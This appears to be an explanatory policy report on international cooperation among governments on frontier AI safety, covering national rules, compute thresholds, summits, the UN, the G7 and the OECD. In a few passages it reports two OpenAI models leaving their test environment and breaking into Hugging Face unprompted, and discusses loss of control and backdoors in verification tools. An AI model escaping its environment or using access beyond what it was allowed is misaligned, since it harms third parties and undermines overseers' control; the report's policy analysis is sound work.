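# International cooperation between governments on frontier AI safety

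## Why governments seek one another's help with frontier AI

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, including models that their developers have not yet released. A general-purpose model can write software, answer questions about biology and operate a computer, so it can help both a hospital and a criminal. International cooperation on frontier AI safety is the effort by national governments to keep these models from causing serious harm, especially outside the country where a company builds them. Governments meet at summits, work through standing bodies, sign joint texts, test models together, and sometimes use trade measures to put pressure on one another.

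Very few countries host the frontier AI industry. The UN's scientific panel on AI estimates that the United States has roughly 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%, according to Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, which leaves about 10% for all other countries. Computing power is only a rough guide to who has good models, and China does better on other measures. It produced 24.2% of notable models in 2024, as China Daily reported from the International AI Safety Report 2026. Its open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were in some cases less than a year behind the best closed ones. The chips come from very few firms, chiefly Nvidia, which designs them, and TSMC of Taiwan, which makes them. For almost every government outside the United States and China, then,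 concerns about a frontier model are concerns about a product made under another country's law.

### Harms that cross borders

Cyberattacks are the harm that governments agree on most readily. Frontier models can find previously unknown software flaws, write working attacks on them and run complex operations with little human input, according to a House Republican Policy Committee (2026) briefing for the US Congress. Much of the world runs the same software, so a flaw that a model finds in one country usually exposes users in others. The US developer Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from public release to keep hackers from exploiting it.

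Biological weapons raise a similar problem with higher stakes. *AI rivalry overshadows push for guardrails at Xi-Trump talks*, a Hürriyet Daily News article, quotes Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, who argued that a terrorist group that used a model to develop such a weapon could cause a catastrophe for both Americans and Chinese. He concluded that the two countries will have to cooperate in the long run, but he rated China's willingness to make robust commitments and keep them as low.

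Loss of control, in which a model acts outside the limits its developer set and people may not be able to stop it, is the more disputed case. In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had left their test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without anyone telling them to. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reported that Brando Benifei, who steered the EU's AI law through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post. The break-in was far less serious than the catastrophes some researchers fear, but it showed how little a foreign government may know about a failure inside a US company.

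Chinese officials also take the possibility seriously. China's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, warns in the preface to its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) that self-improving models may develop faster than people can foresee or control. Still, CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that Chinese policymakers largely regard AI as powerful but governable. President Donald Trump has called AI's existential risks a "hoax". Officials will probably find more common ground on the risk of hacking than on the risk of extinction.

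### Why a state may hesitate to act alone

When one government makes its developers delay a dangerous model until they have fixed it, that country bears the losses from the delay. Every country, including those that did nothing, benefits from the lower chance of a worldwide accident or attack. Each government therefore has a reason to free-ride, leaving the caution to others. The cautious state may not even gain much safety if a foreign company releases a comparable model a few months later.

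Developers can also move to another country, or threaten to. According to Chatham House, a London policy institute, France and Germany cited competitiveness when they successfully lobbied to weaken the EU's requirements for large general-purpose models. This is good evidence that governments fear losing developers, but much weaker evidence that developers leave.

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in June, "The biggest risk to AI is China getting ahead of us," ranking that above safety and job losses (Seth, 2026, *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). His reasoning makes sense if the first country to build a vastly superior system gains a permanent advantage, because even a few months' delay could then be disastrous. The same delay would do far less harm if the lead were temporary or other countries could catch up by copying.

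These arguments apply more strongly to some rules than to others. A short test before release places little burden on a developer, and a government has reason to protect its own citizens whatever other countries do. The EU legislated without waiting for other governments. The United States can regulate most of the leading developers at home, which Chatham House gives as one reason for the country's lack of interest in international limits. The case for waiting is strongest when a measure is a heavy burden and most of its benefit goes to other countries, as with a long pause in training.

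Some governments need help because they cannot afford to examine the models by themselves. Britain committed £100 million over two years when it set up its AI safety institute, a government body that tests advanced models and studies their risks. Chatham House estimates that the big private laboratories spend more than that in a week. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the EU's evaluation unit had 36 staff just before its new powers were due to start.

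### The domestic rules that cooperation must connect

The United States relies on a voluntary scheme. Trump set it up on 2 June 2026 by signing Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). Agencies run a classified benchmark of models' hacking abilities, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they plan to release it to other trusted partners. The order expressly does not authorize compulsory licensing.

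The threshold covers only cyber capability, so a model whose main danger is biological could fall below it. Tanner and colleagues point out that the order also doesn't specify what officials should do with their 30 days beyond identifying the model. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation has separate testing agreements with five developers (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI), and it is unclear whether these will be linked to the process under the order.

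*White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) reports that the White House declared its voluntary testing framework final on 3 August but did not disclose the document, the metrics or a starting date. The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed as an unknown whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. That may be the most important unknown for anyone hoping to test American models jointly. Conner calls the system licensing in practice. In June the administration had used export controls to make Anthropic temporarily withdraw two models. California and New York have also passed frontier-model laws, and a draft bill in Congress would temporarily override some state AI laws, the law firm Pillsbury notes.

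**The European Union** has a binding statute, the AI Act. It requires providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation and have a copyright policy. Providers whose models pose "systemic risk", a legal category meant for the most capable ones, must also evaluate them, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and guard the models against theft. These duties began in August 2025 and cover foreign companies that sell into the EU. The European Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026, and its AI Office can now demand documents, evaluate models and order corrections. Fines run up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

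The EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions for providers of systemic-risk models, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents such providers, describes the supervision before August as very cooperative. The EU has postponed its rules for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, to December 2027 and August 2028, but it has not postponed the duties for general-purpose models.

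China has no single national AI law. Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) reports that on 3 November 2026 an official of China's planning commission promised faster work on a comprehensive one, along with safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems. China has had binding rules on generative AI since August 2023. Since then it has mostly added AI provisions to existing laws, some of which require little. For example, the AI clause in the revised Cybersecurity Law puts no new binding obligations on developers, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*.

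The safety framework that TC260 updated in September is not law either. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* describes the first edition, from 2024, as a "toolbox" that helped prepare for more detailed rules. Chinese officials also point to their work on standards. By the government's count, reported in Xinhua's *China leads development of 78 international standards on AI* (2026), China has led the development of 78 international AI standards. But 49 of those concern particular sectors, such as smart cities and manufacturing, so the total is weak evidence of how China handles its most capable models.

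### Where the governments start from

At the Asia-Pacific leaders' meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, Trump said that the United States opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). His administration believes that America leads because it refused to burden its industry, and that AI's benefits depend on leaving that industry unburdened. Those who share this view can add that an international rule would constrain only the countries that obey it. McGuire's doubts about China amount to the same argument.

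The administration accepts some cooperation. In May it agreed to formal talks with China on AI, and Bessent said the Chinese will talk because the United States is ahead. The Chinese foreign ministry said that in Shenzhen Trump also called for cooperation on "super intelligence", but it described no specific mechanism. Washington prefers to talk about growth and supply chains with friendlier states. In June, the United States and 34 other countries signed a joint statement on AI opportunity.

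China wants a global system for governing AI and a large role in building it. President Xi Jinping called in July for shared governance rules and technical standards, and in Shenzhen he urged coordination with the United States to keep AI under human control. Twenty-nine countries have signed the agreement to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed in 2025 and expects to host in Shanghai. China presents the organization as a way for countries to share in innovation, which appeals to states that fear being left without the technology.

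Beijing, however, has dismissed some AI warnings as "fearmongering" and sees calls to slow development as an attempt to hold China back, according to *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026). Its idea of safety also includes protecting its political regime, which other governments will not want to do. The minister of state security listed danger to the regime among AI's main risks, as *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (Rao, 2026) reported. Chatham House judges that China cannot accept checks that give outsiders access to training processes or to confidential model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. If that is right, China's support for common rules does not extend to such inspections.

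The EU is calling for an international agreement despite American resistance. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, argues that regulation builds the trust that innovation depends on. She has promised to keep enforcing the EU's own rules in the meantime. Chatham House sees Brussels drifting from safety towards competitiveness, and in June the EU joined Pax Silica, a US-led supply-chain initiative. The EU evidently thinks it can pursue both safety and competitiveness.

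The middle powers, states with economic or diplomatic weight but no leading frontier developer, do not share one position. Finland and Norway lead an initiative, signed by 20 other countries and backed by the EU, for an international body to monitor AI safety. Many others are concerned first with access to the technology, and Chatham House thinks this has made them less interested in strict rules. Poorer countries, which mostly depend on American or Chinese technology, have even more reason to put access first. Tanner and colleagues report that when the UN gathered views for its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups chose safety. Proposals that offer these states only restrictions will probably get little support from them.

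### From dialogue to treaty

Governments can cooperate with different levels of commitment. The lightest form is dialogue, such as the talks that the United States and China agreed to in May. A declaration puts shared aims in writing, usually without legal force. In joint testing, government experts examine the same models together. Under a reporting scheme, developers or states regularly disclose what they are doing about risks, as some companies do under the G7's Hiroshima AI Process. A treaty creates obligations in international law. Partners can generally rely more on the later forms in this list, but governments find them harder to accept. Governments do not have to adopt these forms in order. For example, two institutes can test a model together before their ministers have signed anything.

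## Deciding which safety problems need other governments

International cooperation has drawbacks even when it succeeds. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the science by an international group of experts, notes that coordination limits national sovereignty, makes it harder for countries to try out different rules, and can require long negotiations between governments with different priorities. An official who seeks international cooperation on every AI problem will accept these drawbacks for some problems that a domestic law could have solved. Before calling a meeting, the official has to judge whether a problem needs other governments, and then whether it is safe to work on it with them.

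### Four reasons to seek an international answer

*What Should Be Internationalised in AI Governance?* (Dennis, Clare and colleagues, 2024) names four factors that give states a reason to govern AI together. Cross-border externalities are the effects of one country's decisions on people in other countries, such as an epidemic started with the help of a foreign model. Regulatory arbitrage occurs when a firm moves to a country with weaker rules. Uneven governance capacity means some governments lack the staff or expertise for a job that others can do. Interoperability means different countries' rules and standards work together, so a developer does not have to repeat the same test in every market.

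The factors also help identify the right partners. For an externality, the right partner is the government of the country where the developer works. For arbitrage, it is any country that might attract the developer, and for a lack of capacity, it is whoever has the expertise.

Dennis and colleagues applied the factors to nine policy areas. They found strong benefits from international governance in five:

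- oversight of compute providers, the companies that rent out computing power
- content provenance, which means recording whether a person or an AI made an image or text
- model evaluations
- incident monitoring
- risk management protocols

The benefits were lower or mixed for data privacy, data provenance (where training data came from), chip distribution and bias mitigation. The Centre for Future Generations, one of the groups behind the study, concludes in its summary *What should be internationalised in AI Governance?* that governments should handle these four areas nationally or with less international involvement.

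An area can rank low and still be important. Chips matter a great deal, but the few states that control the supply chain can restrict sales without a global agreement, as the United States has done. Bias probably ranks low because much of the harm occurs where people use a system, and because societies disagree about what is fair.

The ranking covers nine policy areas, but officials usually start from a particular danger. An official worried about biological weapons, which are not among the nine, has to work out which areas would reduce that danger (mainly evaluations, risk management and incident monitoring) and look those up.

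### What rivals can safely work on

A problem may need a rival's help and still be a bad subject for joint work. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, described four ways in which joint safety research could backfire:

- It could make AI more capable everywhere, because some safety techniques also improve performance.
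- It could help the rival in particular to catch up.
- It could expose secrets. Two countries that study how AI might attack their digital infrastructure may have to describe that infrastructure to each other.
- It could give a hostile partner the chance to plant a backdoor, a hidden way into a shared system.

They then compared four areas of research, and judged verification and shared protocols to be easier for rivals than infrastructure and evaluations.

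Bucknall and colleagues use "verification" to mean confirming a claim about an AI system or its hardware, such as how much computing power a training run used. Both sides can agree in advance on what they will reveal. Under the Open Skies Treaty, for example, countries let one another fly over their territory, but only with certified sensors of a fixed resolution. Inspectors in a data centre might also see its security systems, and a partner might build a flaw into the verification tools that later lets it fake compliance. To reduce these risks, Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the tools in the open and paying people who find flaws.

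Protocols are even safer, since they mostly consist of what everyone already knows. The main danger is that states and companies use standards bodies to advance their own interests.

Shared infrastructure is riskier because it has many uses. A computing cluster built for safety research could also train a harmful model. But some infrastructure reveals little when shared, such as Inspect, the British AI safety institute's software for running tests.

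Evaluations are awkward because good testers try to draw out the most a model can do, and the techniques they use can also improve the model. For example, telling a model to "think step by step" greatly improved its results on many tasks, and some developers now build that instruction into their products.

These verdicts are based on reasoning about what could go wrong and draw on few actual cases of leaks or sabotage. Bucknall and colleagues also did not try to measure the benefits of cooperation in each area, so their study is most useful when read with the ranking by Dennis and colleagues. The two divide the field differently, so the match below is approximate.

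| Policy area | Benefit of international governance | Suitability for work between rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Compute-provider oversight | Strong | Easier, as verification of computing use, if inspections reveal little else |
| Content provenance | Strong | Easier, as verification of AI-generated content |
| Incident monitoring | Strong | Easier, as a shared definition and reporting standard |
| Risk management protocols | Strong | Easier, as a written protocol |
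| Model evaluations | Strong | Harder, especially for weapons and hacking |

The two studies disagree about evaluations. Evaluations are also what many governments most want to work on together, so a case is worth examining in detail.

### An example: biological misuse

A government that wants to stop people from using AI to make biological weapons could propose that countries share their methods for testing models, or that they share the models' weights so that everyone can examine them.

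All four factors favour sharing test methods. Pathogens cross borders, a developer might prefer the country with the easiest test, few governments can write a good test, and a common method would let countries use each other's results. Sharing with a rival is riskier. Bucknall and colleagues warn that tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities involve sensitive national security information. A precise score could also help someone trying to build a model with the dangerous ability.

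The official can avoid much of this by splitting up the test. Rivals can agree on what counts as a dangerous result, how to report it, and how to check that the test questions were not already in the model's training data. The questions themselves, and the best techniques for drawing out dangerous answers, should stay within the country or be shared only with close allies. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026), an article from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, also predicts that governments will classify some evaluations and scientists will standardize others for open use. Early experiments suggest that secure test environments can keep the test data private, which might eventually let rivals do more together.

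Sharing the weights of a closed model with a rival is a much worse idea. The rival would get everything the model can do and could adapt it to its own purposes. Fine-tuning, or further training for a particular purpose, typically takes less than 1% of the computing power of the original training, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). The safety benefit is small by comparison, since outsiders can run many tests by questioning a model without holding its weights.

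A stolen model is dangerous in any country, so governments share an interest in protecting model weights from theft. Bucknall and colleagues think that rivals could develop common security standards while keeping their own defences secret, as countries have done with cryptography. ICT4Peace's *New Report Finds Emerging AI Safety Convergence* (2026) lists the protection of advanced weights among the safeguards on which national policies could converge.

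This secrecy doesn't apply to open-weight models, which any government can test without asking. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put the best open-weight model 6–7 months behind the best closed models in cyber capabilities. Withholding weights from a rival may therefore delay that rival by months rather than years.

### Thresholds: which models an agreement covers

Once governments have chosen a problem, they have to specify which models their agreement covers. One way is to set a threshold and apply duties only to models above it. Most AI developers can then ignore the agreement, which makes it easier to accept and much easier to check.

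The usual measure is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk above 10²⁵ operations. *The Essential Convergence* (2026), a report by the Mumbai think tank Strategic Foresight Group, proposes a global compact on extreme AI risks. According to GCSP, the report proposes a threshold between 10²⁶ and 10²⁷ operations, combined with demonstrated capabilities well beyond the previous state of the art. South Korea already uses roughly 10²⁶ as a reference point, and China's TC260 framework has a tier for advanced systems near the same level.

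Compute is an indirect measure of danger. Its great advantage is that a developer can estimate it before training starts, whereas nobody knows a model's capabilities until it exists (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*). Compute is also suited to outside checks because it is measurable and few companies have enough of it, according to a United Nations (2025) brief on verification.

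The proposed tenfold band is wide enough to affect which models an agreement would cover. The research group Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, the largest run it lists, took xAI about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. An agreement would cover that model with a threshold of 10²⁶ but not with one of 10²⁷. Outsiders often cannot tell which side of a threshold a model is on. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, Epoch AI gives a range of 5 × 10²⁵ to 2 × 10²⁶ and calls its estimate speculative.

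### Why a fixed number goes stale

Developers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less compute. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses a rate at which the compute needed falls by a factor of about 3 each year. At that rate, a model that required 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips in 2022 would have required about 1,000 in 2024. Estimates of the yearly factor range from 3 to 60, according to *The Closing Window* (2026). A capability that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take 10²⁵ in just over two years at the low end of that range, and in about seven months at the high end.

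Negotiations can easily take longer than seven months, so a threshold could be out of date before governments sign it. *The Closing Window* concludes that the threshold must come down as training becomes more efficient. Eventually even lowering it would fail, because developers could train dangerous models on clusters too small for anyone to monitor.

Developers can also make a model more capable in ways that a count of training compute largely misses, such as letting it reason for longer before it answers or training a small model on the outputs of a large one. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that OpenAI used less compute for the initial training of GPT-5 than for its predecessor. Had the earlier trend continued, that training would have taken about 10²⁷ operations.

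Epoch AI estimates that the compute used in the largest training runs has grown roughly fivefold a year since 2020. A fixed compute threshold will therefore cover more and more models that are no longer at the frontier, even as dangerous models become possible below it.

Capability thresholds avoid this problem because they refer to the danger itself. The US voluntary scheme uses them. But capability tests are still unreliable, and the *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) found experts divided over what role compute should play.

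The effect of pairing the two measures depends heavily on how negotiators combine them. If a model must exceed both the compute and capability thresholds, the agreement would miss a small but dangerous model. If exceeding either is enough, the agreement would cover that model, but someone would have to test many models below the compute threshold to find it. The proposal as GCSP describes it seems to require both. The think tank's president, Sundeep Waslekar, mentioned only the compute figure at the report's launch, according to ICT4Peace. It would probably be safer to cover models that exceed either threshold, and to test those below the compute threshold only if they show some sign of unusual ability.

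Whatever the starting threshold, the agreement needs a way to change it, as *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2024) recommends. GCSP also makes review a condition of the proposed band. Changing the threshold is politically difficult because a country with no model above 10²⁶ gives up little by signing, but may object when a review lowers the threshold and brings its own companies under the rules. Governments would do well to settle who can change the threshold, and by what vote, before anyone knows whom the next change will affect.

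### Agendas that are too wide or too narrow

Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) recognized in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* that AI raises many separate policy issues, which makes a manageable scope hard to define. Each subject added to an agreement gives some government another reason not to sign. If they all sign, it may be because the text commits them to very little. At Seoul in 2024, ministers from 27 countries and the EU reaffirmed their "shared intent" to guide AI towards good uses, but Bucknall and colleagues note that the statement did not represent a joint effort to act on that intent.

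The proposed compact shows how hard it is to set the right scope. Strategic Foresight Group found growing attention to four extreme risks: cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, mass manipulation, and loss of human control. GCSP describes these risks as undisputed, but manipulation, at least, looks much more contentious. Given Beijing's concern for its political regime, a shared rule against manipulation could lead to an argument about political speech.

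ICT4Peace describes a narrower compact, with safeguards against AI that enables weapons of mass destruction and against irreversible loss of control. That leaves out manipulation, but it also seems to leave out most cyberattacks, the harm on which governments agree most readily. In May, Bessent said that the United States and China would set up a protocol to keep the most advanced models away from terrorists. On its own, that protocol would also be too narrow, because it would not help with a model that escapes from its own developer.

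A treaty that covers the right subject can still leave a gap if its wording is too narrow. *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, describes such a gap in the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which prohibited countries from placing nuclear weapons "in orbit around the Earth". The Soviet Union developed a missile that could evade American early-warning radar. It did not violate the treaty because it entered an orbital path but came down before completing a full orbit. The United States and the Soviet Union did not agree on a better-worded ban until 1979.

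Officials can look for such gaps by testing a draft agenda against a past incident. In July, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. The break-in involved neither a weapon of mass destruction nor an irreversible loss of control, so a compact limited to those two dangers, read literally, would not have covered it. GCSP's suggested definition of a critical incident would have covered it, because that definition includes harmful autonomous cyberattacks and behaviour outside intended limits.

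## Choosing among the multilateral forums

Officials can now raise an AI problem in many forums, which are standing bodies or recurring meetings where governments discuss or decide matters together. The forums differ most in their membership. The United States and China both attend the AI summits and belong to the UN. China is outside the G7 and the OECD, and the United States is outside the organization that China is setting up in Shanghai. Forums that include both countries struggle to agree on anything demanding, but some problems cannot be settled without both.

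| Forum | Who sits in it | Who sets the agenda | How it decides | Staff | Main results on AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI summit series | Whoever the host invites (over 100 countries in New Delhi) | The host | Countries choose whether to sign a joint text | Ad hoc | Four declarations, two sets of company commitments |
| UN scientific panel | 40 experts | The panel, within its UN mandate | Experts agree on a report | UN Secretariat | A preliminary report |
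| UN Global Dialogue | All 193 UN members, plus companies and civil society | Two co-chairs, within a UN mandate | Discussion only | UN Secretariat | One session, a plan to link existing initiatives |
| UN Security Council | 15 states, including the United States and China | Its members, under a monthly presidency | Nine votes and no veto | UN Secretariat | A meeting on AI in September 2026 |
| G7 | Seven rich democracies and the EU, plus guests | The country holding the yearly presidency | Consensus | No permanent staff | The Hiroshima AI Process, leaders' declarations |
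| OECD | 38 mostly rich countries | Its members, through committees | Consensus | Large permanent secretariat in Paris | AI principles, shared definitions |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | 38 founding members, including China, Russia and Brazil | Not yet operating | Under procedures in its founding agreement | Headquarters planned in Shanghai | A founding agreement |

### The summits, from Bletchley to New Delhi

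Britain began the summit series in November 2023 with a meeting of about 100 people at Bletchley Park on the danger of frontier AI. The EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration acknowledging the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The declaration required nothing of them, but it put the American and Chinese governments on record together about the risk.

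At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen companies, one of them Chinese, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to assess risks across a model's whole life cycle and to define the level of risk they would consider intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. The governments at Seoul promised much less. China attended but did not sign the ministers' statement.

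According to *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit*, by the US think tank IAPS, several companies that signed the Seoul commitments have yet to publish the safety frameworks they promised, and signatories' openness to outside testing has been uneven. Nobody can penalize them for this. Still, the commitments were specific enough for outsiders to notice when a company broke them, unlike most of what governments have signed at these summits.

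At the Paris summit in February 2025, about 60 countries, including China, signed the final statement, but the United States and Britain refused. US Vice President J.D. Vance warned against excessive regulation in his speech. The British government said the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not adequately address national security. A stronger text might therefore have satisfied Britain but increased the United States' objections.

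New Delhi hosted the fourth summit in February 2026, with delegates from over 100 countries and more than 20 heads of state. Its declaration did not mention frontier AI. IAPS describes the text as largely aspirational language taken from past UN resolutions. The companies signed new commitments to share anonymized data about how people use AI and to improve testing across languages. Michael Kratsios, who led the US delegation, rejected global governance of AI and offered other countries American technology instead. China, usually the louder advocate of multilateral rules, sent a smaller delegation than it had to Paris, perhaps partly because of the Chinese New Year holiday.

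Executives in New Delhi talked more about frontier AI than the governments did. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested that early superintelligence could be a couple of years away and called for an international body like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities.

### Why the agenda drifted

The summits' official themes went from "safety" to "action" to "impact". *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?* (Alanoca and Okolo, 2026) describes a clear move from governance and safety towards innovation and national AI champions.

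The summits have drifted away from safety partly because each host sets the agenda, and hosts have found that summits help attract investment. India followed France's example and announced more than $250 billion in infrastructure investment pledges around its summit. A government seeking that much investment has little reason to feature catastrophic risks prominently. US politics also changed between the Seoul and Paris summits, when Trump replaced a president who had supported the safety agenda. With only four summits to compare, it is hard to say how much each factor contributed.

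Some of the apparent drift also reflects wider participation. The New Delhi summit was the first held in a developing country, and many of the governments there gave priority to access to AI. Even the commitment on languages has some safety value, because safeguards that work in English can fail in other languages.

Alanoca and Okolo complain instead that companies have captured the summits. The New Delhi summit recorded 600,000 participants, compared with just over 1,000 in Paris, and was the first that people could attend without an invitation. Yet the organizers kept civil society groups out of the main discussions on the day the technology executives appeared. The only all-women panel, which raised some of these criticisms, was held in a distant room during the last session of the last day. Alanoca and Okolo want the next host to let civil society groups help design the agenda. That would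 make the summits more representative, but it would not necessarily restore attention to frontier safety, since many of those groups have other priorities.

### Can better design rescue the summits?

In January 2025, just before the Paris summit, researchers working with the Oxford Martin School recommended two tracks of participation and a lasting secretariat for the AI summit series. Eighteen months later, their follow-up paper, *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Schuler and colleagues, 2026), found that the series still had informal structures, agendas driven by the host, and an ad hoc secretariat. Governments had announced hosts through 2028, so the series will probably survive, but they had not adopted the main proposals. The paper renewed those proposals and also called for coordinated agendas and separate technical meetings.

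The two tracks are meant to let public participation grow without crowding out sustained work on frontier AI. A summit could host exhibitions and sessions on subjects such as farming while a smaller group continued the work begun at Bletchley. It is difficult to decide who belongs in the smaller group. Limiting membership to countries with frontier developers would leave little more than the United States and China, but admitting any interested country would soon make the group resemble the summit.

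The case for a secretariat is stronger, though a secretariat could not have made the United States sign the Paris declaration. A permanent staff could have reported every year on which companies had kept the promises they made in Seoul, and could have put unfinished business on the next host's agenda. At present a new host can drop a subject, as India did with frontier AI.

Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) go further in the Chatham House paper *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, arguing that better-designed summits cannot resolve the underlying conflict of interests. They are probably right about binding limits on frontier models. But for smaller tasks, such as following up on existing promises, the summits' poor design does seem to be a large part of the problem, and it would be easy to fix.

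Switzerland will host the next summit in Geneva in 2027. It has no frontier developer to promote and a long history of hosting difficult negotiations, so the summit will be a fair test of how much the host matters. If the declaration again leaves out frontier AI, that would suggest the participants are responsible rather than the host. Officials should also check whether any staff or working groups carry over to the 2028 host.

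### The United Nations: evidence, talk and the veto

The UN General Assembly created two AI bodies on 26 August 2025, in resolution 79/325. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI assesses the evidence, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance gives governments a place to discuss it. Xinhua reported that Iraq's representative, speaking for the developing countries in the Group of 77 and China, called for fair access to AI and respect for sovereignty. Denmark, speaking for the EU, emphasized shared knowledge and help for developing countries. Safety was only one of the reasons these governments wanted the new bodies.

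The panel has 40 members from all regions, and its co-chairs are the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa. Its preliminary report found that the length of software tasks AI agents can complete doubles roughly every four to seven months, while reliable methods of controlling the agents lag behind. It also warned that by the time evidence of a danger is clear, it may be too late to act. Yet according to Tanner and colleagues, the co-chairs deliberately made no policy recommendations, because they thought recommendations would politicize the panel's work.

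Because of that restraint, an official can cite the panel to show a reluctant government that a risk is real, and the government cannot easily dismiss it as a rival's opinion. The panel does not help governments settle what to do about the risk.

The Global Dialogue first met in Geneva on 6–7 July 2026, after six months of consultations that drew more than 1,500 written submissions. The ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia chaired it. Safe, secure and trustworthy AI was one of its four themes, alongside the opportunities of AI, unequal access to it, and human rights and oversight. The United States sent a senior adviser from the White House science office, who spoke about adoption and growth. Governments usually send someone more senior to a meeting they expect to affect their policy, which suggests that the United States did not expect this one to affect its own.

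The main idea to come out of Geneva was a "Dialogue of Dialogues". It would connect existing initiatives so that countries could use one another's terms, risk categories and incident reports, without creating a global regulator. Costa Rica suggested having a minimum version in place by 2027. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) supports the plan but acknowledges that the plan cannot impose binding constraints on the United States or China. The paper argues that other countries would benefit most, because they could avoid choosing between incompatible American, Chinese and European rules.

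Even this modest plan could run out of time. The panel has a three-year term, but the Dialogue is currently due to meet only once more, in New York in May 2027. The General Assembly created the Dialogue, so a new UN secretary-general could not abolish it alone but could give it less attention. If the New York session ends without a new mandate or a first set of shared definitions, officials will have good reason to move that work elsewhere.

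The Security Council, which held a meeting on AI on 23 September 2026, can make decisions that bind every UN member, a power the other UN forums lack. But the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France can each veto a resolution, so the Council cannot bind either of the leading AI powers against its will. At a July discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarized, experts doubted that the UN's September meetings would achieve much unless the United States and China first cooperated on a specific issue, such as responding to incidents with open-weight models or reporting AI risks in the financial sector. An official could reasonably use the Council to draw attention to a danger, but would need agreement from Washington and Beijing before it could adopt a rule.

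### Smaller clubs: the G7 and the OECD

The G7 is small enough for leaders to have a real conversation, and it includes the United States, where most frontier developers are based. At its summit in Évian, France, on 15–17 June 2026, leaders had a working lunch with technology executives, including the heads of several AI developers. Kirton (2026), in *G7 Leaders–CEOs Cooperative AI Governance*, counts this as only the second formal session between G7 leaders and private companies, after one about the internet in 2011.

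Kirton, who studies the G7 at the University of Toronto, argued that the session was needed because none of the leaders was an expert on AI and all had been shocked by what Anthropic's Mythos model could do to their computer systems. He hoped the executives would persuade Trump that America needed its allies' help on cybersecurity, child protection and competition with China. Such a meeting lets leaders talk to people who know things about unreleased models that no government knows. It also gives companies a private chance to shape the rules they will have to follow.

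The results were narrow. The G7 leaders adopted nine declarations, one of which called for a safer digital space for children. That declaration covered age-appropriate chatbots and joint measures against AI-generated sexual abuse material. The leaders also discussed sharing information about AI incidents, days after a US restriction had cut off their countries' access to two American models. But their texts did not mention the G7's own Hiroshima AI Process, which had been updated only the month before.

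Kirton gives a more favourable picture of the group's reliability. By his figures, members' compliance with the G7's AI and quantum commitments from 2018 and 2025 was 74%, and the United States' was 76%. Average compliance with the wider set of digital commitments that leaders made in 2025 was 91%. These scores are good, but they depend on how much the members promised, and a pledge to support innovation is easy to keep. Still, the scores suggest that members might take a more demanding pledge seriously if the G7 adopted one.

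The OECD, an organization of mostly rich democracies, is slower and attracts much less attention, but it has a large permanent staff, which the summits and the G7 lack. Its members adopted principles on AI in 2019, and the EU's AI Act uses a definition of "AI system" very close to the OECD's. It also runs the reporting website for the Hiroshima process and has developed categories for AI incidents, which experts in the July discussion wanted more countries to adopt.

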